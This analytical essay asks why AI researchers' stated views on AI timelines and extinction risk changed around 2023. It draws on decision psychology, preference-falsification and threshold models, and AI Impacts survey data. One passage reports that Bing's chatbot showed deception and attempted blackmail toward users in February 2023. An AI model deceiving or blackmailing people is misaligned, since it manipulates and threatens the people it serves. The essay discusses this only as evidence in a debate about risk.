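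In January 2023 Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, told a group of journalists and executives that "in terms of underlying techniques, ChatGPT is not particularly innovative", as ZDNet reported in *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. He thought it was well put together. According to Popular Science, he said that Google, Meta and "half a dozen startups" had very similar models. After the remarks caused a fuss, he explained on Twitter that he was criticising the public's perception of ChatGPT as a unique breakthrough, not OpenAI's work.

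LeCun worked for a competitor whose own chatbots had just embarrassed it, but Carpenter reported that AI researchers generally agreed with him on the substance. Gary Marcus, who disagrees with much of the field, also agrees. His *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (2025) dates the core technology to the transformer, a network design Google published in 2017, and to OpenAI's first GPT model of 2018.

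But LeCun's remark was about techniques, and a familiar technique can produce unfamiliar abilities at a larger scale. Researchers could agree with him and still not have known, before they tried ChatGPT, how well such a system could hold a conversation.

### Learning from experience and from description

Psychologists have studied how people's choices differ depending on whether they learn the same facts by reading or by trying things out. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) had 100 students at the Technion in Israel choose between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read descriptions of the gambles, such as an 80% chance of winning 4 points versus 3 points for certain. The other half saw only two buttons. Each click drew one outcome from that button's gamble, and students could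 click as often as they liked before making the single choice that counted.

In that example, 36% of the students who read the description chose the gamble, compared with 88% of those who clicked. When the choice was between a 10% chance of 32 points and a certain 3 points, the readers gambled more often than the clickers, 48% compared with 20%. Across six such problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. The readers chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, and the clickers chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were.

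Hertwig and colleagues gave two reasons for the clickers' behaviour. First, the clickers clicked only about 15 times per problem across both buttons, so many never saw the rare outcome. In the second example, 18 of the 25 clickers never saw the 32 points. Second, they gave more weight to the outcomes they had seen most recently. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with only 59% for the first half.

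Later research supports the finding but reports a smaller gap. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports an average gap of about 19 percentage points when one option is safe, as in both examples, and 7 points when both are risky. Some critics think the gap is only sampling error, since people cannot give weight to outcomes they have never encountered. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that sampling error does not fully explain it.

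The effect of small samples is the finding from these experiments that best applies to GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The experiments don't show that experience simply impresses people more than words do. A researcher who typed a few clumsy prompts into GPT-3 and got nonsense was like a student who clicked seven times and never saw the 32 points. GPT-3 could give good answers, but the researcher hadn't seen any. ChatGPT gave good answers so often that a handful of questions would turn some up. This parallel holds even if the critics are right that sampling error explains the whole gap.

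Hertwig and Wulff also found that people often let experience take precedence over description, and that they give a warning less weight if it comes after safe experiences. By 2020, researchers had years of experience with clumsy chatbots, and many of them plausibly discounted the papers on GPT-3 and PaLM for this reason. The experiments cannot establish this, because they tested people choosing between gambles with fixed odds, while AI researchers read technical papers for a living and were judging a technology that kept changing.

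The psychology of learning from experience suggests that using chatbots every day should have made researchers less afraid of a rare AI disaster. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so people know about the possibility only from descriptions, while millions have had harmless chats with ChatGPT. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that if two children in 10,000 have a seizure as a side effect of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, a doctor would have to give 3,466 vaccinations for an even chance of seeing one. A doctor who relies on experience may therefore underestimate the risk. Using chatbots can explain why researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner, but any new fear must have come from elsewhere, such as an argument about what powerful AI would do.

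### Whether ease of use is itself new evidence

A critic could accept most of this and still argue that ease of use is a property of the model. GPT-3 needed examples and careful wording, while ChatGPT could work out what someone wanted from a careless question, which is itself an ability. Leike made a similar point to Heaven. He denied that ChatGPT was fundamentally more capable, but said that it did more of what people want, and called that "amazing progress". Fedus added that the conversations OpenAI included in the training made a big difference. Barnett's surprise at how much fine-tuning could do was also partly about the technology, not only about his own prompts.

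The two explanations overlap here. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said that ChatGPT mattered because of its usability, not its underlying model, and he counted both the interface and RLHF as part of that usability. But RLHF, unlike the interface, changed the model itself.

OpenAI published InstructGPT in January 2022, along with tests in which people preferred its answers to GPT-3's. These tests showed that a little further training made a base model much more helpful. This was important, but researchers who learned it from ChatGPT in December were learning something that had been public for ten months. Only the improvements from training on added conversations were new, and OpenAI's own tests suggest that these were modest.

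Which explanation is right also matters for forecasting. Researchers who believe that ChatGPT's abilities were new in November 2022 will think that AI improved greatly within a few months, and may expect it to do so again. Those who realise they had overlooked the same abilities since early 2022 should conclude that AI was further along than they had thought, not that it had suddenly sped up. They have a different reason to shorten their timelines, because if they missed this much in one model, current models may also have abilities that nobody has yet brought out.

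A free chatbot can also change what people expect from AI without changing when they expect human-level AI. In *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT*, Geoffrey Miller, who teaches psychology, wrote that his timeline for AGI had hardly moved, but that he now expected much earlier upheaval from weaker systems, starting with schools and universities, where students could have an AI write their essays. His reaction was reasonable even if GPT-3.5 could have written the same essays in March, since few students would have paid for an API and learned to prompt it.

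Ease of use is weakest as an explanation for why researchers changed their views after GPT-4. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, curious researchers had been using a chat window for more than three months, so they had already seen what an easier interface could show them. Bengio said that he saw progress on deliberate reasoning after GPT-4 came out, and the chat window cannot explain that because he had been using it since the winter.

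## The view that public attention made concern easier to voice

Both explanations so far assume that researchers said what they believed, so a change in what they said in 2023 must have followed a recent change in belief. But a researcher who privately thought in 2020 that AI might cause a catastrophe had reasons to keep quiet. Colleagues might have taken the idea for science fiction, and an employer might not have liked it. If ChatGPT and the publicity that followed made this opinion less embarrassing, many researchers could have started voicing it in 2023 without having learned anything new about AI.

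### Smoke, alarms and embarrassment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, described this kind of silence in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students answer a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky attributed this to pluralistic ignorance, in which each student tries to look calm while watching the others, who are also trying to look calm.

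A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms go off when nothing is burning. Yudkowsky argued that people leave anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He thought AI researchers already had reason for concern, but predicted that there would never be such an alarm for AGI, because people could always dispute what a new advance meant. The FAQ page *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists advances that people had proposed as signs that AGI was close, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI has since done all of these, and most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent.

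Yudkowsky also suspected that much of the confidence that AGI was far away was for show. He recalled a conference panel where most of the famous researchers agreed that it was very far off, while two kept quiet. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Nobody answered at first, and then two people made tentative suggestions. He concluded that the panellists had been saying what they thought sober scientists ought to say. This is one anecdote from a man with a stake in the argument, and the panellists may have found the question hard. If the two quiet researchers disagreed with the others, they fit this explanation, which depends on some researchers having kept such views to themselves.

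Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers at the research group AI Impacts, tentatively agreed that people act less cautiously when they fear looking scared, but doubted that they need an alarm to overcome that fear (Grace 2021). People often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. Grace also pointed out that scientists became concerned about the ozone layer and genetic engineering without any single moment that settled the matter. A few people worried early and put up with the embarrassment, which made it less embarrassing for others.

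Grace did think that some events work a little like alarms, and that these are more likely to be social than technical. Stephen Hawking's statement that AI was a problem was more like an alarm than the victory of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, because someone else had taken responsibility for judging the danger. Evidence can also help if it doesn't depend on the speaker's own judgement. She wrote that it is better to be able to say "have you seen GPT-3 though?" than to say that AI seems scary.

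She wrote this in 2021, so she thought GPT-3 could already serve this purpose. But most people she might have said it to had never used GPT-3. By early 2023, a worried researcher could assume that journalists, politicians and university deans had tried ChatGPT, and that they knew others had too. So ChatGPT could make concern easier to voice even if it had no new abilities compared with GPT-3.5.

ChatGPT also seemed smart in conversation, which, according to Yudkowsky, was one of the conditions researchers had set for believing that AGI was near. He had assumed that an AI that could do this would already be an AGI, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay later asked whether ChatGPT therefore counted as one. Yudkowsky had not allowed for an AI that could impress researchers in conversation while falling well short of AGI.

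### How a few speakers can become many

"Preference falsification" is the economist Timur Kuran's term for misrepresenting one's preferences in public to avoid the social penalties of honesty. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the idea to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. The CIA concluded in September 1977 that Iran was an island of stability, and the monarchy fell 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. In Kuran's account, people who dislike a government hide their opposition as long as the opposition looks weak. When it begins to look a little stronger, some of them come forward, which makes it look stronger still.

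In Kuran's model, each person weighs reputation against integrity. People gain more from publicly supporting a camp as its share of supporters grows, but they suffer more the further it is from their private preferences. Those preferences stay the same.

A made-up example shows how this could work for AI researchers. Suppose a worried researcher would lose 5 points of reputation by speaking out alone, and 1 point less for each colleague who has already spoken. Staying silent would mean losing 2.5 points of integrity. The researcher stays silent if two colleagues have spoken, because speaking would lose 3 points, but speaks if three have, because the loss falls to 2. Now suppose the subject gets more public attention, which reduces the loss from speaking out alone from 5 points to 4. The researcher now speaks after only two colleagues have, despite being no more worried than before.

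In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must do something before that person will. His example was a potential riot of 100 people, but ten worried researchers can illustrate the same idea. The first has a threshold of 0 and will speak whatever the others do. The second has a threshold of 1, the third a threshold of 2, and so on up to 9. The first researcher speaks, which is enough for the second, and the two of them are enough for the third, until all ten have spoken.

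If the second researcher's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first researcher speaks and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. Changing one person's threshold reduces the number who speak from the whole group to one. The table adds two more cases.

| Thresholds of the ten researchers | How many of them speak |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
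| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, after one outsider has spoken | 10 |
| 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, after one outsider has spoken | 1 |

A small rise in public attention can therefore lead many more people to speak, either by lowering one person's threshold or by adding one more speaker. In the last row it has no effect, because everyone else is waiting for five speakers. The model shows that a small rise could have been enough in 2023, but it cannot show that this happened, because nobody knows the researchers' thresholds.

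Granovetter's main warning was against guessing what individuals want from what a group does. He imagined two almost identical crowds, one with 100 rioters and one with a single rioter. Newspapers would describe the first as "a crowd of radicals" and the second as solid citizens who watched a troublemaker break a window. Few researchers voiced worry about AI in 2020 and many did at once in 2023, but it would be equally risky to conclude that few were worried in 2020 or that many had only just become worried in 2023. It would also be wrong to assume that those who spoke in 2023 had been worried all along.

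Kuran and Granovetter both suggest who might speak first. In Kuran's model, some people's opinions count for more, so the opinion of one winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, might count as much as those of several ordinary researchers. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait longer than tenured colleagues before joining a strike, because they have more to lose. By the same reasoning, famous and independent scientists would speak out about AI before employees of AI companies do.

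### The warnings of 2023

In February 2023, users published conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed the deception and attempted blackmail that Carlsmith described. Anyone who found these conversations disturbing could show them to others instead of defending a theory about future machines. The chatbot was no threat to anyone's survival, but it made the idea of an AI system behaving badly seem less strange.

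In March, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (Goudarzi, 2023). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI, organised the letter. Wertheim, in the critical response *AI as Symptom and Dream*, quotes the signers' description of an "out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds". The signers also asked whether people should automate away all jobs and develop non-human minds that might eventually replace them. Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, but Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, notes that few people at the leading AI companies did.

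Signing the letter could still invite ridicule. In an email discussion that Young (2023) joined the day after the news broke, Georg Rehm, who works at a German AI research centre, called the letter "nothing but hype" and recommended a critique by Emily Bender.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a 22-word statement signed by more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. They agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but LeCun did not. The signatories also included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

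The organisers' stated aims match the theory closely. In an introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, they wrote that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks of advanced AI. They wanted to overcome this obstacle and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm creates common knowledge in the same way. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, thought the organisers had succeeded. He told ABC News, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that it was now common knowledge that the people working on AI considered the threat real.

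Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. He said that even people in the AI community wrongly believed that only a handful of their colleagues were "doomers". Kuran describes a similar mistake in *Now out of Never*, his article about Eastern Europe in 1989. East Europeans had hidden their dislike of their governments, which misled everyone, themselves included, about whether an uprising could succeed.

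The signatures also spread roughly as the threshold model predicts. The organisers first showed the statement to a few famous experts, including Hinton, who had just left Google. It then circulated at several of the big AI companies, where some employees signed.

The difference between March and May is probably the best evidence that some people held back until concern became easier to voice. GPT-4 was already out when the letter appeared, and no comparable model followed in the next two months, so company leaders had little new evidence about AI's abilities that would explain why they signed in May. But the letter's signers wanted companies to stop some of their work, while the statement committed nobody to anything. Hendrycks said that he had deliberately avoided a long list of proposals so that people who disagreed about the details could still sign. The company leaders may therefore have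 signed without changing their beliefs, either because other people had spoken first, because the statement required so little of them, or for both reasons.

The signers' own histories are more mixed. Some had warned the public years before. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay mentions that Stuart Russell had openly joined the worried side, and that Musk had tweeted about *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI smarter than people. They correspond to the people with very low thresholds, who speak whether or not others do. The essay also cites a 2016 paper by Amodei, John Schulman and four others as an example of useful work on making AGI safe. Schulman and Amodei both signed the statement in 2023, so they had at least been working on the problem for seven years.

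These people were worried before ChatGPT, but they had not hidden it, so they are not examples of preference falsification. Examples would be people who worried in private, stayed silent in public and spoke out in 2023. Hendrycks said there were many, but he named none in the interview. As the statement's organiser, he had reason to describe it as a release of hidden opinion, but he was also in a good position to know, since he had been collecting the signatures.

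### A survey before and after a talk at Harvard

Attention can also change opinions by getting people to listen to arguments they would otherwise have ignored. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard with Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Soares made his case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

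The two men polled the audience anonymously before and after the event, and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). They asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The 89 people whose two answers they could match chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, but this overstates the change. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

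How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title and was already far more worried than most people. Before the event, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a poll that year. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to give a higher number after hearing a speaker warn of extinction. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. The drop among the experts comes from only two people.

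Even so, the study helps to distinguish two effects attention might have had in 2023: persuading people, and making them more willing to admit worries they already had. Because the poll was anonymous, nobody had to hide their worry beforehand, so the increase probably came from persuasion or a wish to please the speaker. This persuasion worked best on newcomers. Professional AI researchers who had heard about these risks for years were more like the people in the lower half of the table, whose views hardly changed. Publicity may have persuaded researchers who had never given the risks much thought, but it is less likely to have changed the minds of those who knew the arguments well.

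### Researchers who say they changed their minds

The main problem with this explanation is that several of the most famous researchers say their beliefs changed. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that Hinton told a conference in May 2023 that he had recently changed his views about how well the systems could reason. Bengio had talked publicly for years about job losses, automated weapons and biased data, so he was already willing to discuss AI's dangers. He also wrote a technical argument explaining his doubts about scaling, which someone who only wanted to avoid embarrassment would have had no need to do.

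Yudkowsky would reply that people often misread their own feelings. He thinks many who say they are too uncertain to act are really afraid of looking foolish. He suggests a test for people who feel unable to act on a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years. They should imagine that everyone else also gave it 50% and agreed on what to do about it. If acting feels very different in that case, their uncertainty was not really about AGI. By this reasoning, a researcher might sincerely report a change of belief in 2023 when it was the opinions of the people around them that had changed.

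Some researchers may have hidden their worries even from themselves, but this version of the theory is very hard to test, because no survey could have detected those worries and any change of mind would fit. If researchers hid their worries only from other people, anonymous surveys should have picked them up before ChatGPT, and there is some evidence that they did. Grace wrote in 2021 that the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI destroying the world or something equally bad, and Kestin and Soares report a median of 5% for human extinction or something similar in a 2023 survey. So researchers were already acknowledging in surveys a danger that few of them discussed in public. The theory explains changed beliefs about timelines less well, because the famous researchers who shortened theirs gave specific reasons.

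Margaret Mitchell, who used to lead Google's AI ethics team, told O'Brien she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade of influence at Google, especially after the company forced out Bender's co-author Timnit Gebru in 2020. Google forced Mitchell out too. Their treatment shows that criticising AI from inside a company could be risky, as the salience view requires. But they spoke anyway, well before ChatGPT, when public attention was much lower, about harms they could already document, such as discrimination and hate speech.

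### When warnings bring rewards

Kuran's model also implies that once warning about AI becomes popular, people who are not very worried may gain by joining in. Suppose a researcher loses 2.5 points of integrity by exaggerating but gains 3 points from interviews and invitations. The researcher will exaggerate, and someone who listens only to public statements will overestimate how worried researchers are, after underestimating it a few years earlier.

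Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who ran the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, held a similar view. She told MIT Technology Review in June 2023 that "ghost stories are contagious" and that it is exciting to be afraid. The magazine observed that an extreme view had become a mainstream talking point. Aidan Gomez, who helped invent the transformer and later ran the AI company Cohere, told O'Brien that some of the fears relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination". Roose noted that researchers who predicted disruption within a few years sometimes did not explain how it would happen.

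Whittaker and Gomez explain why warnings might spread beyond the evidence, but not why the first people gave them. The pressure to join in was also not very strong, since LeCun, Gomez and others kept disagreeing in public with no obvious harm to their careers. Exaggeration probably accounts for some of the public alarm in 2023, which is a good reason not to treat signatures as forecasts.

Critics also suspected that the warnings served the AI companies. A company that says its technology could threaten humanity is telling investors and customers that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. Talk of future superhuman machines can draw attention away from the faults of products already on sale, as some of O'Brien's interviewees feared. Regulation can also protect established firms if new competitors find it harder to comply. Altman supported requiring the makers of the largest models to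 register for a government licence.

This suspicion fits some of the evidence. Most employees of the leading companies did not sign the letter calling for a pause that would have hurt their employers, while their bosses signed the statement, which required nothing of them. But the executives may have been sincere as well as self-interested, and Amodei had published on AI safety long before his company sold a chatbot. The suspicion fits Bengio and Hinton poorly. Bengio, unlike the other two Turing winners, never took a job with a technology giant, and he signed the letter. Hinton had already left Google when he signed the statement, although he had invested in the company run by Gomez, who was complaining about fearmongering.

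## Which beliefs moved, and when, in surveys and forecasts

Bengio and Hinton are famous, Barnett makes forecasts, and the signatories of the 2023 public warnings chose to sign, so they can't represent the thousands of AI researchers who said nothing in public. Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, surveyed such researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with nearly the same questions each time. It anonymises the answers, so researchers who feared ridicule could still be candid.

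The three explanations predict different patterns in these answers. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 were new evidence, researchers' forecasts should have changed between 2022 and 2023, and GPT-3 should already have changed them a little. If researchers changed their minds because they could try the models, forecasts should have stayed the same through GPT-3 and PaLM and changed after ChatGPT. If researchers only became more willing to say what they thought, their anonymous answers should have stayed the same throughout and shown plenty of worry before anyone voiced it publicly.

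After ChatGPT, researchers forecast human-level AI many years earlier than they had before, but their estimates of the danger hardly changed.

### How AI Impacts arrives at a date

For its first two surveys, AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. In 2016, 352 replied. In 2022, 738 replied, or 17% of those contacted, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). That survey ran from 12 June to 3 August, opening two years after the GPT-3 paper and two months after Google announced PaLM, and closing about four months before ChatGPT came out. The third survey ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, nearly seven months after GPT-4. AI Impacts added four publication venues that year and got 2,778 replies, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

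The main question concerns "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

AI Impacts asks half the respondents in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. It asks the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. It fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year the average reaches 50%.

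The date comes from averaging respondents' probabilities, so it is not the opinion of a typical respondent. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 5%, 50% and 95%, the average is 50% and the panel's date is 2047, although two of the three strongly disagree with it.

Averaging the years themselves would be worse, because some respondents answer "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 answers. Among respondents who were asked how many years it would take for machines to have an even chance of being able to do every occupation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

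### The date for human-level AI

The question about occupations is AI Impacts' other way of asking about human-level AI. It calls the event "full automation of labor", and defines it as the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. These are the years in which the average probability reached 50%:

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
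| Machines can do every task (HLMI) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved by one year. AI Impacts at first described the timeline as about eight years shorter, because respondents put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 37 years away in 2022. But six of those eight years were the time that passed between the surveys.

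GPT-3 and PaLM therefore barely changed the average forecast. GPT-3 may have encouraged researchers, with disappointments elsewhere cancelling the effect. The forecast date for automating every occupation was 28 years later in the second survey than in the first. Grace and colleagues also found that 15 of the 18 tasks AI Impacts had asked about in 2016 had later dates in the newer surveys. So did the jobs of truck driver, surgeon and shop assistant, while the job of AI researcher had an earlier date. This would make sense if researchers had become more hopeful about software and less hopeful about machines that work in the physical world.

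However, survey respondents in 2022 showed little excitement about recent progress. AI Impacts asks respondents whether the area of AI they know best progressed faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. In 2016, 67% chose the second half. In 2022, two years after GPT-3, only 56% did.

After ChatGPT, survey respondents' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, and their date for the automation of every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Both changes cut the remaining time by about a third. Respondents put HLMI 37 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023, and they put full automation 142 years away in 2022 and 93 years away in 2023.

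Their forecasts for particular achievements changed much less. AI Impacts asked in both years about 32 separate tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a song that could pass for a famous singer's. On average the expected dates moved one year earlier, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. This is partly because respondents already expected most of these tasks soon, which left no room for a shift of 13 years. In 2023 they expected all but six of that year's 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years.

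Respondents heavily revised their distant forecast but mostly kept their dates for the steps leading to it. This is odd if ChatGPT mainly taught researchers that machines were better at particular tasks than they had thought, because the dates for those tasks should then have moved a good deal.

The surveys fit both the evidence view and a more sceptical one. On the evidence view, a researcher who became surer that scaling would keep working had little reason to change a forecast about laundry in 2030, but good reason to change one about machines that can do everything. A sceptic can reply that forecasts for the distant future rest on less evidence, so the mood of the year can shift them more easily.

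The surveys are also too far apart to show which event mattered. In the fourteen months between them, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Bing's chatbot misbehaved, and thousands of people argued about the open letter. The 2022 survey is more informative because PaLM's results were already public and the forecast date was still 2060. This favours the idea that researchers had to use a model before it affected their views, although some respondents work in other areas of AI and may not have read about PaLM.

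Researchers answering in private gave much earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022. At least on timelines, this is clear evidence against the version of the salience view in which researchers only became more willing to speak.

### Whether the fall is real

AI Impacts' headline dates come from different sets of respondents, and the four venues it added in 2023 might have brought in researchers who had expected HLMI sooner all along. But in the first version of their paper on the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that, where they checked, respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to those of the whole sample.

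Where respondents come from can also affect the results. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a survey that reached many more of them would produce an earlier date without anyone changing their mind. Grace notes in *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the surveys' methods, that they were less likely than average to respond in 2023. She concludes that a perfectly representative survey would have produced a somewhat earlier date and a somewhat higher estimate of risk.

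Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, so enthusiasts or worriers could be overrepresented. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Grace's defence is persuasive about the survey's level of worry, but a comparison between years depends on the same sort of people replying each time. The response rates of 17% and 15% are at least similar.

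The wording of the questions has a larger effect on the forecasts than any of these changes. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within 17 years. For those asked to give probabilities for fixed years, the figure was 34 years. Nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives the two groups' answers equal weight.

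This makes 2047 an uncertain estimate, but it doesn't explain the change, because AI Impacts also split its respondents between the two wordings in earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues compared the respondents who had to name years in each survey, and found that the difference between 2022 and 2023 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). They also note that the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is still shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. That is weaker evidence, since 34 years from 2023 is 2057, only three years before the old date.

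The gap between tasks and occupations is stranger still. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents put the occupations almost 70 years later. They may have read the two questions differently. Those who got the one about occupations had also just worked through several particular jobs and named one that would be among the last to go, which may have made them more cautious. (The jobs they named most often were in computing and mathematics.)

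Adamczewski thinks reporting the two dates separately is a mistake, because people will repeat whichever one they like. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave either date, six of which gave only the one for tasks. So he pooled the answers to both questions and took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. The result is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, but little confidence that the median is better than the mean.

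This method changes the survey's 2047 date to 2073, which is a serious reason for caution in quoting the survey as a prediction. It matters less for who changed their views and when. Adamczewski reanalysed only the 2023 survey, but both dates he pooled moved earlier after 2022, so a pooled date should have moved earlier too. Between 2016 and 2022, one date barely moved and the other moved 28 years later, so pooling would make any effect of GPT-3 even less visible.

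His analysis also shows how little researchers agree. A quarter of them would put the chance that machines can do all human work by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter would put it above 60%. The gap between these groups is far larger than the change in the field's overall view.

### Estimates of the danger

AI Impacts asks researchers to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, and to assign probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the median answers from the first survey, and the later surveys repeated the question.

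| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average chance of an extremely bad outcome | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median can stay at a round number such as 5% even when quite a few respondents become more worried, because many people give exactly that answer. But the average chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

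AI Impacts also asked some respondents directly how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The average answer was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. When it asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI, the average went from 20.5% to 19.4%. The medians stayed at 5% for the first question and 10% for the second. Only about 150 people answered each question in 2022, and their answers varied widely, so a small change could have gone undetected, but a rise of more than about four points would probably have been visible.

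The researchers' average estimate of the chance of disaster rose between 2016 and 2022, when the subject got much less attention, and fell in 2023, when Hinton left Google and hundreds of experts signed a statement about extinction. Most people would expect the reverse. Bengio took the 2023 survey, as did Dan Hendrycks, who had organised the statement, but two people among 2,778 are too few to noticeably change the average.

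This is a problem for the evidence view as an account of the whole field. Bengio thought the race between companies had made AI more dangerous. Other researchers could watch the same race, but the typical respondent evidently found it less alarming than he did, since the typical estimate did not rise.

A researcher can become more frightened without giving a higher probability of disaster, because the question is conditional on HLMI arriving and leaves out when. If a researcher keeps the chance that HLMI ends in disaster at 5% but raises the chance of HLMI by 2050 from 40% to 52%, the chance of disaster by 2050 rises from 2% to 2.6%. Disaster becomes more likely within the researcher's lifetime, though not overall. This effect is too small to account for a change as large as Bengio's.

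The figures fit the salience view much better. Nearly half of the respondents in the summer of 2022 privately gave AI at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and very few of them can have been saying so in public. In a survey of natural language processing specialists that Michael and colleagues ran in May and June 2022, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Private concern was therefore already common by 2023, but the surveys can't show that the people who spoke up that year were the ones who had been worried in 2022.

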